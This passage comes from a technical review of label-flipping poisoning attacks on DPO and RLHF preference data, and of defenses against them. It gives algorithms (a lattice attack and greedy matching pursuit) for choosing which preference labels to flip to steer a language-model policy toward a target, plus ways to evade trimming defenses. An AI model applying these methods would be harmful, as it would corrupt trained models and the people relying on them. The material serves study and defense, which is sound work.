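The factor $2\sqrt d$, which is about 55 for 768 features, is unnecessary. In their second paper, from October 2026, Yang and colleagues show that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two log-linear policies is at most half the squared distance between their parameters. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that relates this divergence to the policy distance, then limits the policy distance to $\varepsilon/m$.

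Even the tighter bound can be useless if $m$ is small. The penalty ensures that $m$ is at least $\lambda$, but $m$ may be barely larger than that if the data leave some direction unconstrained. With a residual of 0.1 and $m = 0.01$, the bound on the policy distance is 10, although no two policies can be more than 2 apart.

### Hardness and the minimum number of flips

With a single feature, each $v_i$ is a number, and the attacker has to choose some of these numbers so that they add up to a given total. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. With more features, the same selection has to match several totals at once. Even deciding whether a suitable set of flips exists is NP-hard in general, so Yang and colleagues assume that one does and study how to find it.

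A simple lower bound follows from the lengths of the vectors. Each feature vector has length at most 1, so each $v_i$ has length at most $2\beta$, and the number of flips must be at least

$$\frac{\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon}{2\beta}.$$

For $\beta = 0.1$ and a target gradient of length 20, an exact attack needs at least 100 flips. It needs more unless all its vectors have the maximum length and point in the same direction.

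Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip, so the attacker may need more flips to cancel a fixed $g^\dagger$. But $g^\dagger$ usually changes too, because apart from the penalty's contribution, it is a weighted sum of the same vectors $v_i$, which shrink with $\beta$. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments with language models, a lower $\beta$ made the attack stronger.

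### Three vectors and one target

Three flip vectors in two dimensions are enough to defeat both a greedy search and the usual relaxation:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = (0, 1), \qquad v_3 = (0.9, 0.9), \qquad t = (1, 1).$$

The exact solution flips the first two pairs. A greedy search starts with $v_3$, which points straight at the target, and leaves a residual of $(0.1, 0.1)$, whose length is 0.141.

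*Recovery of Binary Sparse Signals with Biased Measurement Matrices* (2018) describes the standard relaxation for problems of this kind. The relaxation minimizes the total weight $\sum_i x_i$ subject to $Vx = t$, with each $x_i$ between 0 and 1. Here the constraint requires $x_1 = x_2 = 1 - 0.9x_3$, so the total weight is $2 - 0.8x_3$, which is smallest at $x_3 = 1$. The solution is therefore $(0.1, 0.1, 1)$, and rounding it selects only $v_3$.

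If ten annotators had judged each pair unanimously, the attacker could make the fractional flips by changing individual judgments. Changing one judgment on each of the first two pairs and all ten on the third would take 12 changes, compared with 20 for the whole-flip solution. With one annotator per pair, rounding removes the two small corrections that made the relaxed solution exact.

An attacker who can tolerate a residual of 0.15 would prefer $v_3$, since it takes one flip instead of two. The greedy search and the rounded relaxation fail only for an attacker who needs a smaller residual.

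### The lattice attack

The Binary-Aware Lattice Attack (BAL-A) combines the residual and the number of flips in one objective:

$$F_M(x) = \|Vx - t\|^2 + M^2\sum_i x_i.$$

The penalty $M$ determines how much each flip adds to the objective. In the three-vector example, the objective is $2M^2$ for the exact attack, $0.02 + M^2$ for flipping only $v_3$, and 2 for making no flips.

| $M$ | $v_1$ and $v_2$ | $v_3$ alone | No flips | Lowest |
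|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 2 | $v_1$ and $v_2$ |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 2 | $v_3$ alone |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.27 | 2 | No flips |

The exact attack has the lowest value only if $M^2 < 0.02$, or $M < 0.141$. Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. Let $K^*$ be the smallest number of flips in an exact attack, and let $\rho_k$ be the smallest residual possible with $k$ flips. Then minimizing $F_M$ gives an exact attack with $K^*$ flips if

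$$\rho_k^2 > M^2(K^* - k) \quad\text{for every } k < K^*.$$

They call this the separation condition. In the example, $\rho_0^2 = 2$ requires $M < 1$, and $\rho_1^2 = 0.02$ requires $M < 0.141$. No value of $M$ works for every dataset, because if a single flip reaches the target exactly but its vector is shorter than $M$, making no flips has a lower objective value.

Minimizing $F_M$ over zeros and ones is still hard, so the attacker lets each $x_i$ be any integer. They also append $n$ coordinates to each $v_i$, all zero except for an $M$ in position $i$, and append $n$ zeros to $t$. The integer combinations of the extended vectors form a lattice, a regular grid that may be skewed. The squared distance from the lattice point with coefficients $z$ to the extended target is $\|Vz - t\|^2 + M^2\sum_i z_i^2$, which equals $F_M$ when every coefficient is 0 or 1.

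The attacker then looks for a lattice point close to the target in three steps:

1. Lenstra-Lenstra-Lovász (LLL) reduction replaces the extended vectors with shorter, more nearly perpendicular ones that generate the same lattice.
2. Babai's nearest-plane method goes through the new vectors from last to first. It rounds each coefficient to the nearest whole number and subtracts that multiple before calculating the next.
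3. The attacker converts the result back to the original vectors and clips any coefficient outside the range from 0 to 1.

The reduction changes the result even with three vectors. For $M = 0.1$, nearest-plane rounding with the original vectors starts with $v_3$, calculates a coefficient of 0.68 and rounds it to 1. The other two coefficients then round to 0, which gives the same wrong answer as the greedy search. LLL reduction finds the short combination $v_3 - v_1 - v_2 = (-0.1, -0.1)$, which replaces the first two flips with the third. With this vector in the basis, rounding gives $v_1$ and $v_2$.

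### Conflicting guarantees for the penalty

A second guarantee requires a large $M$, so that coefficients such as 2 become too costly. Let $B$ be the length of the longest flip vector, and suppose that some attack with $K^*$ flips has a residual of at most $R$. Then the lattice point nearest the target has only the coefficients $-1$, 0 and 1 if $M$ is at least

$$M_0 = \frac{B\sqrt{K^*} + \sqrt{B^2K^* + 6BR + 3B^2}}{3}.$$

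To exclude $-1$ as well, the theorem considers only nonnegative coefficients, a restriction that neither LLL reduction nor nearest-plane rounding enforces.

Yang and colleagues warn that the two guarantees may require different values of $M$. For exact attacks, the required values always differ. Removing one flip from an exact attack leaves a residual equal to that flip's vector, so $\rho_{K^*-1}$ is at most $B$, and the separation condition requires $M < B$. But with $R = 0$, $M_0$ equals $B$ for a single flip and is larger for any other number of flips. In the three-vector example, $M_0$ is 1.55, about eleven times the separation threshold.

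Both guarantees apply to the true minimum, which LLL reduction and nearest-plane rounding only approximate. At the setting used in the tests, the worst-case bound allows a point $\sqrt n\,2^{n/2}$ times as far from the target as the nearest one, or about 240 million times as far for 50 pairs. The method does far better in practice, but the computation it needs also grows quickly with the number of pairs.

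### Binary matching pursuit

The second algorithm, the Binary Matching Pursuit Attack (BMP-A), is a greedy search for an attacker with a budget of $K$ flips. The attacker starts with the residual $r = t$. At each step, they calculate

$$\frac{|v_i^\top r|}{\|v_i\|}$$

for every pair they have not yet flipped, flip the one with the highest value, and subtract its vector from $r$. They stop when the residual is small enough or the budget runs out.

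The attacker never reverses a flip or checks whether the next one will shorten the residual $r$. Subtracting $v_i$ shortens $r$ only if $v_i^\top r > \|v_i\|^2/2$. In the three-vector example, a second flip after $v_3$ increases the residual's length from 0.141 to 0.906. Because the score uses an absolute value, the attacker may even choose a vector that points away from the residual.

The recovery guarantee depends on the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two flip vectors. Suppose $K^*$ flips reach the target exactly, and let $b$ be the length of the shortest flip vector. Matching pursuit finds precisely those flips if

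$$\mu < \frac{b}{(2K^* - 1)B}.$$

A version for approximate attacks also requires a small enough residual. The three vectors violate the condition because their coherence is 0.707, above the limit of 0.262.

This condition is very hard for preference data to meet. Even with vectors of equal length, recovering ten flips requires a coherence below $1/19$, so every two vectors must be within about three degrees of perpendicular. With 768 features and many more preference pairs than features, the Welch bound implies a coherence of at least about 0.036, so the guarantee can cover at most 14 flips.

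### Certificates that no attack can succeed

Yang and colleagues also prove that no set of $K$ flips can reduce the residual to $\varepsilon$ if either of these conditions holds:

$$\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon > \sqrt K\,\|V\|_2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad (\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

The first bound uses the spectral norm $\|V\|_2$, the largest factor by which $V$ can stretch a vector. A choice of $K$ flips is a vector of length $\sqrt K$, so multiplying it by $V$ gives a vector of length at most $\sqrt K\,\|V\|_2$. The second bound comes from expanding the squared length of a sum of $K$ vectors. Each vector's squared length contributes at most $B^2$, and each of the $K(K-1)$ inner products between different vectors contributes at most $\mu B^2$.

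For one flip in the three-vector example, the second condition holds whenever $\varepsilon$ is below $1.414 - 1.273 = 0.141$. This certificate cannot be improved, because flipping $v_3$ leaves a residual of $0.141$.

The second certificate becomes weaker as the coherence rises. If every vector has length at most 1, adding the lengths shows that 100 flips can shift the gradient by at most 100. A coherence of 0.263 lowers this limit to 52, but a coherence of 0.807 lowers it only to 90. Yang and colleagues measured both coherences on subsets of real preference data, and the higher one comes from the randomly chosen subset.

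Each certificate holds against every selection algorithm but covers only one target policy. Another equally harmful policy may be easier to reach. A defender also needs clean labels to calculate $g^\dagger$.

### Tests with planted flips

Yang and colleagues tested both algorithms by choosing a random set of flips, using the sum of their vectors as the target, and checking whether the algorithm could recover the set. The target was therefore always reachable, but because the flips were random, it was not a policy that an attacker would have a reason to want.

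The real data came from Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a collection of preferences from Reddit, with features from the small language model DistilBERT.

| Algorithm and data | Pairs | Features | Planted flips | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, random vectors | 20 | 64 | 5 | Nearly perfect for $M$ below about 0.68 |
| Matching pursuit, random vectors | 200 | 200 | 1 to 60 | Perfect up to 3 flips, then gradually worse |
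| Lattice, SHP | 50 | 768 | 7 | Nearly perfect for small $M$, much worse above 1.32 |
| Matching pursuit, SHP | 401 | 768 | 10 | Better on a low-coherence subset than a random one |

The lattice attack began to fail close to the separation threshold on both kinds of data. The values of $M_0$ were far higher, at 1.69 for the random vectors and 6.72 for SHP, and recovery was already poor at those values. So the attacker should choose a small $M$, even though only a large one guarantees coefficients of 0 and 1. Calculating the separation threshold requires checking every smaller set of flips, which Yang and colleagues could do only because the problems were so small.

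On random vectors with a coherence of 0.197, matching pursuit's guarantee covers three flips, but the algorithm still recovered most of the planted flips even when there were well over three. On the random SHP subset, where the coherence was 0.807, it chose more wrong pairs as its budget grew, and later choices sometimes increased the residual.

Both algorithms exactly recovered seven planted flips in a set of 50 SHP pairs. The lattice attack took 0.69 seconds and matching pursuit took 0.00014 seconds, which is about 5,000 times faster. After retraining, the distance between the clean and attacked policies was 0.224 out of a maximum of 2, so flipping 14 percent of the labels moved about 11 percent of the probability from some responses to others.

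Yang and colleagues contrast this with a distance of about 0.012 between policies trained on the recovered flips and on the planted ones. That distance comes from other SHP runs, and it hardly changed even when the lattice attack missed the planted flips. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the small training sets, on which different flips can produce similar policies. The 0.012 is therefore poor evidence that the attacker has to find the right flips.

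Another problem is that every test had at least as many features as pairs. If the flip vectors are linearly independent, as random ones almost certainly are, $Vx = t$ has only one solution. Ordinary linear algebra then finds the planted flips without a lattice or a greedy search. The combinatorial difficulty arises when there are many more pairs than features, as in most preference datasets.

### A target without planted flips

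In the October paper, Yang and colleagues used matching pursuit on 160,000 SHP pairs with 384 features. The target model was as far from the reference model as the clean model was, but in the opposite direction. Flipping all 160,000 labels would produce exactly this model, so they tested how close an attacker could get with 48,000 flips, or 30 percent.

The algorithm left a residual 9.4 percent as long as the target gradient. The target was 40.3 from the clean parameters, and the attacked model ended up 30.7 from them, so it was at least 9.6 from the target. A small relative residual can therefore leave the model far from the target parameters, particularly when training has no penalty to guarantee a minimum curvature, as in this run.

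Aimed flips still did much more damage than random ones. The average divergence between the clean and attacked policies was 0.289 for matching pursuit and 0.041 for random flips. Flipping the 48,000 pairs with the longest vectors, regardless of direction, gave 0.155. Some of the random flips had no effect because the two responses had identical features in 35,256 of the pairs. The features probably matched because the encoder read only the first 256 tokens of each prompt and response together, so a long prompt could cut off both responses.

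At smaller budgets, the attack fell well short. The next table shows the share of the target gradient's length that remained after the attack, averaged over three runs, in tests on 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets.

| Labels flipped | SHP | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67% | 70% | 68% |
| 10% | 49% | 52% | 48% |
| 20% | 24% | 27% | 27% |
| 30% | 10% | 17% | 15% |

A better choice of 300 flips might leave less than two thirds of the gradient, because greedy selection isn't guaranteed to find the best set. But the recovery guarantee covers only a handful of flips, far fewer than these budgets allow.

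### Networks whose features change

For a policy that is not log-linear, a flip shifts the gradient by

$$v_i(\theta) = \beta\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x_i) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x_i)\big).$$

The formula is exact, but the vector now depends on the parameters, so it changes during training. An attacker can still calculate all the vectors at the target parameters and choose flips that make the gradient there zero. However, a neural network's loss is generally not convex, so a zero gradient may occur at a saddle point or at a minimum that training never reaches, and a small residual no longer bounds the distance to the target.

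The calculation also becomes much larger, because each vector has as many entries as the network has parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one pair's vector takes up 28 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Matching pursuit uses only inner products, so the gradient compression that Min and colleagues developed for influence estimates might help, although it would add errors.

Yang and colleagues tried the attack on a small nonlinear policy with eight hidden units and 272 trainable parameters. They obtained the target by training on 6,000 pairs with every label reversed, then used matching pursuit to choose 1,800 flips. The residual was about 10 percent of the target gradient's length, and the attacked policy diverged from the clean one by 0.213. The attack can therefore work without a constant shift, at least in a network this small. Neither paper tests it on a policy that generates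 text.

The shift is also constant for linear reward models like those Kusaka and colleagues study, so an attacker can use the same algorithms to choose which labels to flip in the first stage of RLHF. The guarantees then cover only the reward parameters, not the final policy.

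## Limiting the damage of a bounded number of flips

Most of the attacks described so far use an approximate search, so when one fails, a better choice of flips might still succeed. In the four-point SVM example, an auditor who followed the gradient would find a flip that causes one error and miss one that causes two.

A successful attack gives a lower bound on the worst damage that $K$ flips can do, and a certificate gives an upper bound that holds whichever labels the attacker picks. An exact certificate gives the worst-case damage itself, while the bound from an incomplete one may be far above it.

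### Relabelling suspicious points

Early defenses had no such proofs. In 2018, Paudice and colleagues proposed label sanitization, in which the defender corrects suspicious labels before training. They expected a damaging attack to flip the labels of points far from the decision boundary, where a wrong label stands out among its neighbours. The defender finds each training point's $k$ nearest neighbours and, if at least a share $\eta$ of them have the same label, gives the point that label.

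They tested the defense against their greedy attack on a linear classifier with 100 training points. With $\eta = 0.5$ and 20 flips, it brought the error back to about its clean level on two datasets and slightly above it on the third. Without an attack, the defense raised the error slightly, probably because it changed some correct labels. The defender needs a small set of trusted labels to choose $k$.

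The attacker in these tests ignored the defense, but an attacker who expects it can flip neighbouring points together. Suppose six similar points lie far from all others, and the defender uses $k = 5$. If the attacker flips four of them, each of the other two has four flipped neighbours out of five, so the defender gives it the wrong label. Each flipped point has three flipped neighbours out of five and keeps its wrong label, so the defense increases the number of wrong labels from four to six. Paudice and colleagues acknowledge that attack points that serve the same objective would require more advanced techniques.

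### A vote over randomly flipped labels

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) replaces the search for bad labels with a vote among the classifiers the defender would get by flipping every training label independently with probability $q$ and then training. Each classifier's prediction for a given test input is weighted by the probability of the flips that produced it. The class with the larger total wins, and $p$ is its share.

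If an attacker has changed $r$ labels, the random flips start from a different dataset. But they also blur the difference, since any label may flip again. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions of training labels is

$$r\,(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q},$$

which shrinks to zero as $q$ approaches 0.5. A general result on smoothing then guarantees the same winner as long as

$$r \le \frac{-\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\log\frac{1-q}{q}}.$$

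A prediction that wins 99 percent of the vote is safe from 4 flips at $q = 0.3$ and from 80 at $q = 0.45$. However, noisier labels make the vote closer, so a defender cannot simply increase $q$.

Certifying 100 flips at $q = 0.3$ requires the losing class to have less than about $10^{-30}$ of the vote, which is too small a share to establish by training on random samples of labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore use least-squares classification on fixed features, where the score of a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels. A Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a random sum is likely to be from its average, gives the certificate without sampling. The features have to come from other data or from training without labels, because flipped labels could otherwise corrupt them.

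The next table shows accuracy in percent on handwritten ones and sevens, with 13,007 training images. The attacker may choose a new set of flips for every test image.

| Labels flipped | Undefended, after attack | Certified, $q = 0.3$ | Certified, $q = 0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 94.0 | 78.6 |
| 100 | 91.6 | 89.2 | 75.4 |
| 500 | 46.7 | 74.7 | 70.0 |
| 1,000 | 15.0 | 57.3 | 65.6 |
| 2,000 | 0.7 | 40.9 | 59.5 |

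No attack within the budget can lower the certified figures, but a better attack would lower those for the undefended network, which come from attacks that Rosenfeld and colleagues call "quite rudimentary". However, a classifier that always gives the same answer would also have about 50 percent certified accuracy, so the certificates for 2,000 flips are of little use.

Rosenfeld and colleagues then attacked the smoothed classifier by flipping the labels that most affected the weighted sum. Its accuracy after the attack was less than 10 percentage points above the certified accuracy, and the gap was smaller with less noise. They attribute the gap to the looseness of the Chernoff bound and expect the true robustness to be closer to the attack result. Together, the certificate and the attack give a much tighter estimate of robustness than an attack alone could.

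### Exact certificates for very wide networks

Smoothing certifies a classifier designed for the purpose, whereas Sabanayagam and colleagues certify ordinary network training, using the integer program described earlier for SVMs. This works because an infinitely wide network trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on its last layer makes the same predictions as an SVM with the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs by the inner product of the network's parameter gradients. The certificate is exact only for infinite width. If the narrowest layer has $w$ units, the network's output differs from the SVM's by on the order of $\ln w/\sqrt w$, with high probability.

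They applied the method to graph neural networks, which are often trained on few labels. On a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled nodes, the worst single flip left 86 percent of a standard network's test predictions unchanged, the worst two left 56 percent, and the worst three left 47 percent. These averages assume an attacker who must choose one set of flips for all test nodes.

An attacker with a single target is much harder to defend against. Four flips were enough to change any chosen prediction of any graph network tested, although no single set of four flips could change more than 60 percent of the predictions for the networks compared. A certificate for the whole test set therefore gives little reassurance about any particular input.

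Mohgaonkar and colleagues certified predictions on standard image datasets by making the SVM constant $C$ so small that sorting finds the attack with the fewest flips. On CIFAR-10, they certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 flips, or 2 percent of the training labels. However, their network had one hidden layer without a nonlinear activation and used features that another network had learned without labels, so the result is closer to a certificate for a linear classifier than for an image network trained from scratch.

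Mohgaonkar and colleagues also improved an older defense that splits the data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each, and takes a majority vote. One flip affects only one classifier, so the number of flips needed to reverse the result is at least about half the winning margin. This is the minimum if a single flip always changes a classifier's vote. Mohgaonkar and colleagues instead calculated how many flips each classifier could withstand. With 10 classifiers, they certified half of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images against at least 219 flips, compared with 173 for 1,000 classifiers.

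### Removing the pairs whose flips would matter most

The certificates above are for classifiers. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed two defenses for DPO, Trim-K and Soft-Trim-K, which build on the fixed vector $v_i$ that a flip adds to the gradient of a log-linear policy. A flip reverses the sign of $v_i$ but not its length, so the defender can calculate

$$s_i = \|v_i\|$$

from data that may already be poisoned. This score measures how much a flip of pair $i$ could change the gradient. It contains no information about whether anyone has flipped the pair. ALIBI and outlier removal, by contrast, depend on the trained model to recognize wrong labels.

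In Trim-K, the defender removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. In Soft-Trim-K, the defender keeps every pair but gives the pair with rank $r \le K$ the weight

$$e^{-(K+1-r)/\tau}.$$

A small $\tau$ makes this almost the same as Trim-K, and a large one makes it almost the same as ordinary DPO. At the main experiment's setting, the highest-scoring pair has a weight of 0.09, the pair halfway down the top $K$ has 0.30, and the last has almost 1.

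### Defense bias and surviving attack

Removing pairs changes the trained model even if all labels are correct. Let $F$ be the average DPO loss on the full clean data and $F_G$ the average on the clean pairs that the defender keeps. Let $\tilde F_G$ be the loss on the kept pairs with the attacker's labels. Yang and colleagues split the error in the gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla\tilde F_G - \nabla F = \underbrace{(\nabla F_G - \nabla F)}_{\text{defense bias}} + \underbrace{(\nabla\tilde F_G - \nabla F_G)}_{\text{surviving attack}}.$$

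Suppose there are ten pairs with a single feature $v$. Two have $v = 2$, the other eight have $v = 0.5$, and the attacker can flip two. At the reference model, each clean pair contributes $-v/2$, so the average gradient is $-0.4$. If the attacker flips the two pairs with $v = 2$, the average becomes 0.

Trim-K removes these two pairs, which leaves a clean average of $-0.25$ and so a defense bias of 0.15. The attacker can then do the most damage by flipping two short pairs, which moves the average by another 0.125. The total error is 0.275, compared with 0.4 for undefended DPO. If nobody attacks, undefended DPO has no error, but Trim-K still has an error of 0.15.

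Let $\delta$ be the highest score among the kept pairs, $N$ the number of pairs, and $S$ the sum of the $K$ removed scores. Then the surviving attack is at most $K\delta/(N-K)$ and the defense bias is at most $(K\delta + S)/N$. These bounds hold for every set of $K$ flips, whereas the impossibility certificates for log-linear DPO cover one target policy at a time.

They cannot show that trimming helps, though. Without any defense, $K$ flips can change the average gradient by at most $S/N$, and the combined bound for Trim-K is this term plus two more. In the example, the combined bound is 0.625, although the actual error at the reference model is at most 0.275. Trimming helps only if the true defense bias is well below its bound, and the defender cannot calculate that bias without clean labels.

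As in the analysis of attacks on DPO, the gradient error and the smallest curvature of the loss together limit how far the parameters and the policy can move. Here, this holds if training stays within a distance $R$ of the reference model. The limits are again very loose when the curvature is small. A quadratic penalty with weight $\lambda$ raises the curvature by $\lambda$, but it also pulls the model towards the reference, which adds at most $\lambda R$ to the gradient error.

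### A test with 48,000 flips

Yang and colleagues tested the defenses on the dataset from their large attack experiment, which had 160,000 SHP pairs with 30 percent of the labels flipped. They set $K$ to 48,000, the actual number of flips. Using 100 candidate responses to each of 5,000 new prompts, they measured the divergence from a policy trained by ordinary DPO on clean data. This measures how well a defense preserves the clean policy but doesn't assess the quality of the answers.

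The attacker flips the pairs with the highest scores in the top-impact attack and the pairs chosen by matching pursuit in the targeted attack. The penalty weight is 0.001 throughout, and the defender sets $K = 0$ when there is no attack.

| Training method | No attack | Random flips | Top-impact attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
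| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

Against the top-impact attack, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018, and Soft-Trim-K reduced it to 0.064. This attack is the easiest possible one for Trim-K to defend against, because the attacker flips exactly the pairs that the defender removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from training on 112,000 pairs instead of 160,000.

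The targeted attack is a more realistic test, and here trimming alone made matters worse. It removed only 42 percent of the flipped pairs. About 27,800 flips remained, a quarter of the smaller training set, and the defender had also discarded about as many honest pairs.

Most of the protection against the targeted attack came from the penalty, which reduced the divergence from 0.289 to 0.1296 without any trimming. Adding Trim-K lowered it a further 9 percent, to 0.1176, and adding Soft-Trim-K instead lowered it 5 percent, to 0.1232. Trimming the same number of pairs at random gave a divergence 0.009 higher than Trim-K with the same penalty, so using the scores to choose which pairs to trim helped somewhat.

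Two older methods designed for shifts in the data, WDPO and KLDPO, did better than either new defense against the targeted attack, but their divergence was nearly as high without an attack because they change the training either way. The noise correction in rDPO worked best against random flips but gave the highest divergence under the targeted attack, even though it was given the true flip rate.

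Neither attacker took the defense into account. An attacker who knows $K$ could flip only pairs that Trim-K keeps. The theoretical bounds cover this attack, but Yang and colleagues did not test it.

### Small budgets and a misjudged K

Thirty percent is far above the budgets of most attacks described so far. Yang and colleagues varied the targeted attack's budget in smaller tests with 6,000 training pairs. The figures below are divergences over only the two responses in each test pair, so they cannot be compared with those in the previous table.

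| Labels flipped | SHP, DPO | SHP, penalty only | SHP, Trim-K with penalty | HH-RLHF, DPO | HH-RLHF, penalty only | HH-RLHF, Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.038 | 0.083 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.039 | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.071 |

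At a budget of 5 percent, the defended policy was at least twice as far from the clean policy as the undefended one. The penalty caused almost all of this extra distance. Results on a third dataset, UltraFeedback, were similar.

These averages are also a poor measure of attacks on a single response, such as the promotion attack that needed about 90 flips. Such an attack could succeed while barely changing the average divergence, and nobody has tested Trim-K against it.

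A defender has to guess $K$. The theoretical guarantee no longer applies if the guess is too low, and the defender discards honest data needlessly if it is too high. Training on 160,000 clean pairs with $K$ set to 48,000 gave a divergence of 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

The choice of $K$ mattered little when the defender also used the penalty. Against a fixed attack on 20 percent of the labels, varying the assumed budget from 0 to 32 percent changed Trim-K's divergence on SHP from 0.039 to 0.036. Without the penalty, trimming more pairs increased it from 0.074 to 0.089. Yang and colleagues also chose $K$ by comparing policies with the clean policy on held-out data, but a real defender has no clean policy. Even with this comparison, fewer than half of the chosen budgets were as large as the true one.

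### Policies that are not log-linear

For a neural network, the vector $v_i$ changes during training, so the ranking of pairs can become outdated and the bounds on the parameters and the policy are no longer guaranteed.

The early results are still encouraging. Yang and colleagues tested the defenses on the small nonlinear policy they had attacked with matching pursuit. With 30 percent of the labels flipped and the same penalty in each case, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.141 to 0.115 and Soft-Trim-K to 0.128. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps lowered the divergence with Trim-K to 0.106.

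To apply this to a large language model, the defender would have to compute a gradient for every pair, but could discard each gradient after calculating its length. This avoids the storage problem an attacker faces when choosing flips by direction.

### More annotators for each pair

Wu and colleagues recommend a simpler measure, a majority vote among annotators. It works for any model and does not require an estimate of $K$, but they did not test it.

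As with the vote between classifiers, the protection depends on the margin. An attacker must change five judgments to reverse a unanimous vote of nine annotators, but only one to reverse a five-to-four vote. The table extends the earlier calculation, in which four of 70 annotators were malicious, to nine annotators per pair and to clearer questions. It shows how often the attackers could decide the majority, assuming that annotators are assigned at random and that all pairs are equally contentious.

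| Annotators per pair | Two honest annotators agree 61% of the time | Two honest annotators agree 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 6.9% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 5.8% | 0.01% |

Nine annotators almost eliminate the threat when the right answer is usually clear. At 61 percent agreement, roughly the rate for harmlessness in BeaverTails, they give no protection, because honest votes are so often close that the attackers still decide the outcome. In reality some pairs are clearer than others, so extra annotators would protect only the clear ones.

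An attacker who can see and edit the stored judgments gains even more from close votes. At 61 percent agreement, about 18 percent of pairs with nine annotators split five to four, and the attacker can reverse each of these by changing one judgment. Training on the share of votes instead of the majority removes this advantage, since one judgment then moves a label by only a ninth. The four malicious annotators would still control 5.7 percent of the total weight, but they could no longer completely reverse a pair unless all the other annotators on it were also malicious and voted the same way.

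Having several annotators vote on each pair is expensive. A budget of 90,000 judgments covers 90,000 pairs with one annotator each but only 10,000 pairs with nine, so the model trains on fewer distinct comparisons. Redundancy also doesn't protect against a malicious training platform, which can change the labels after the vote.
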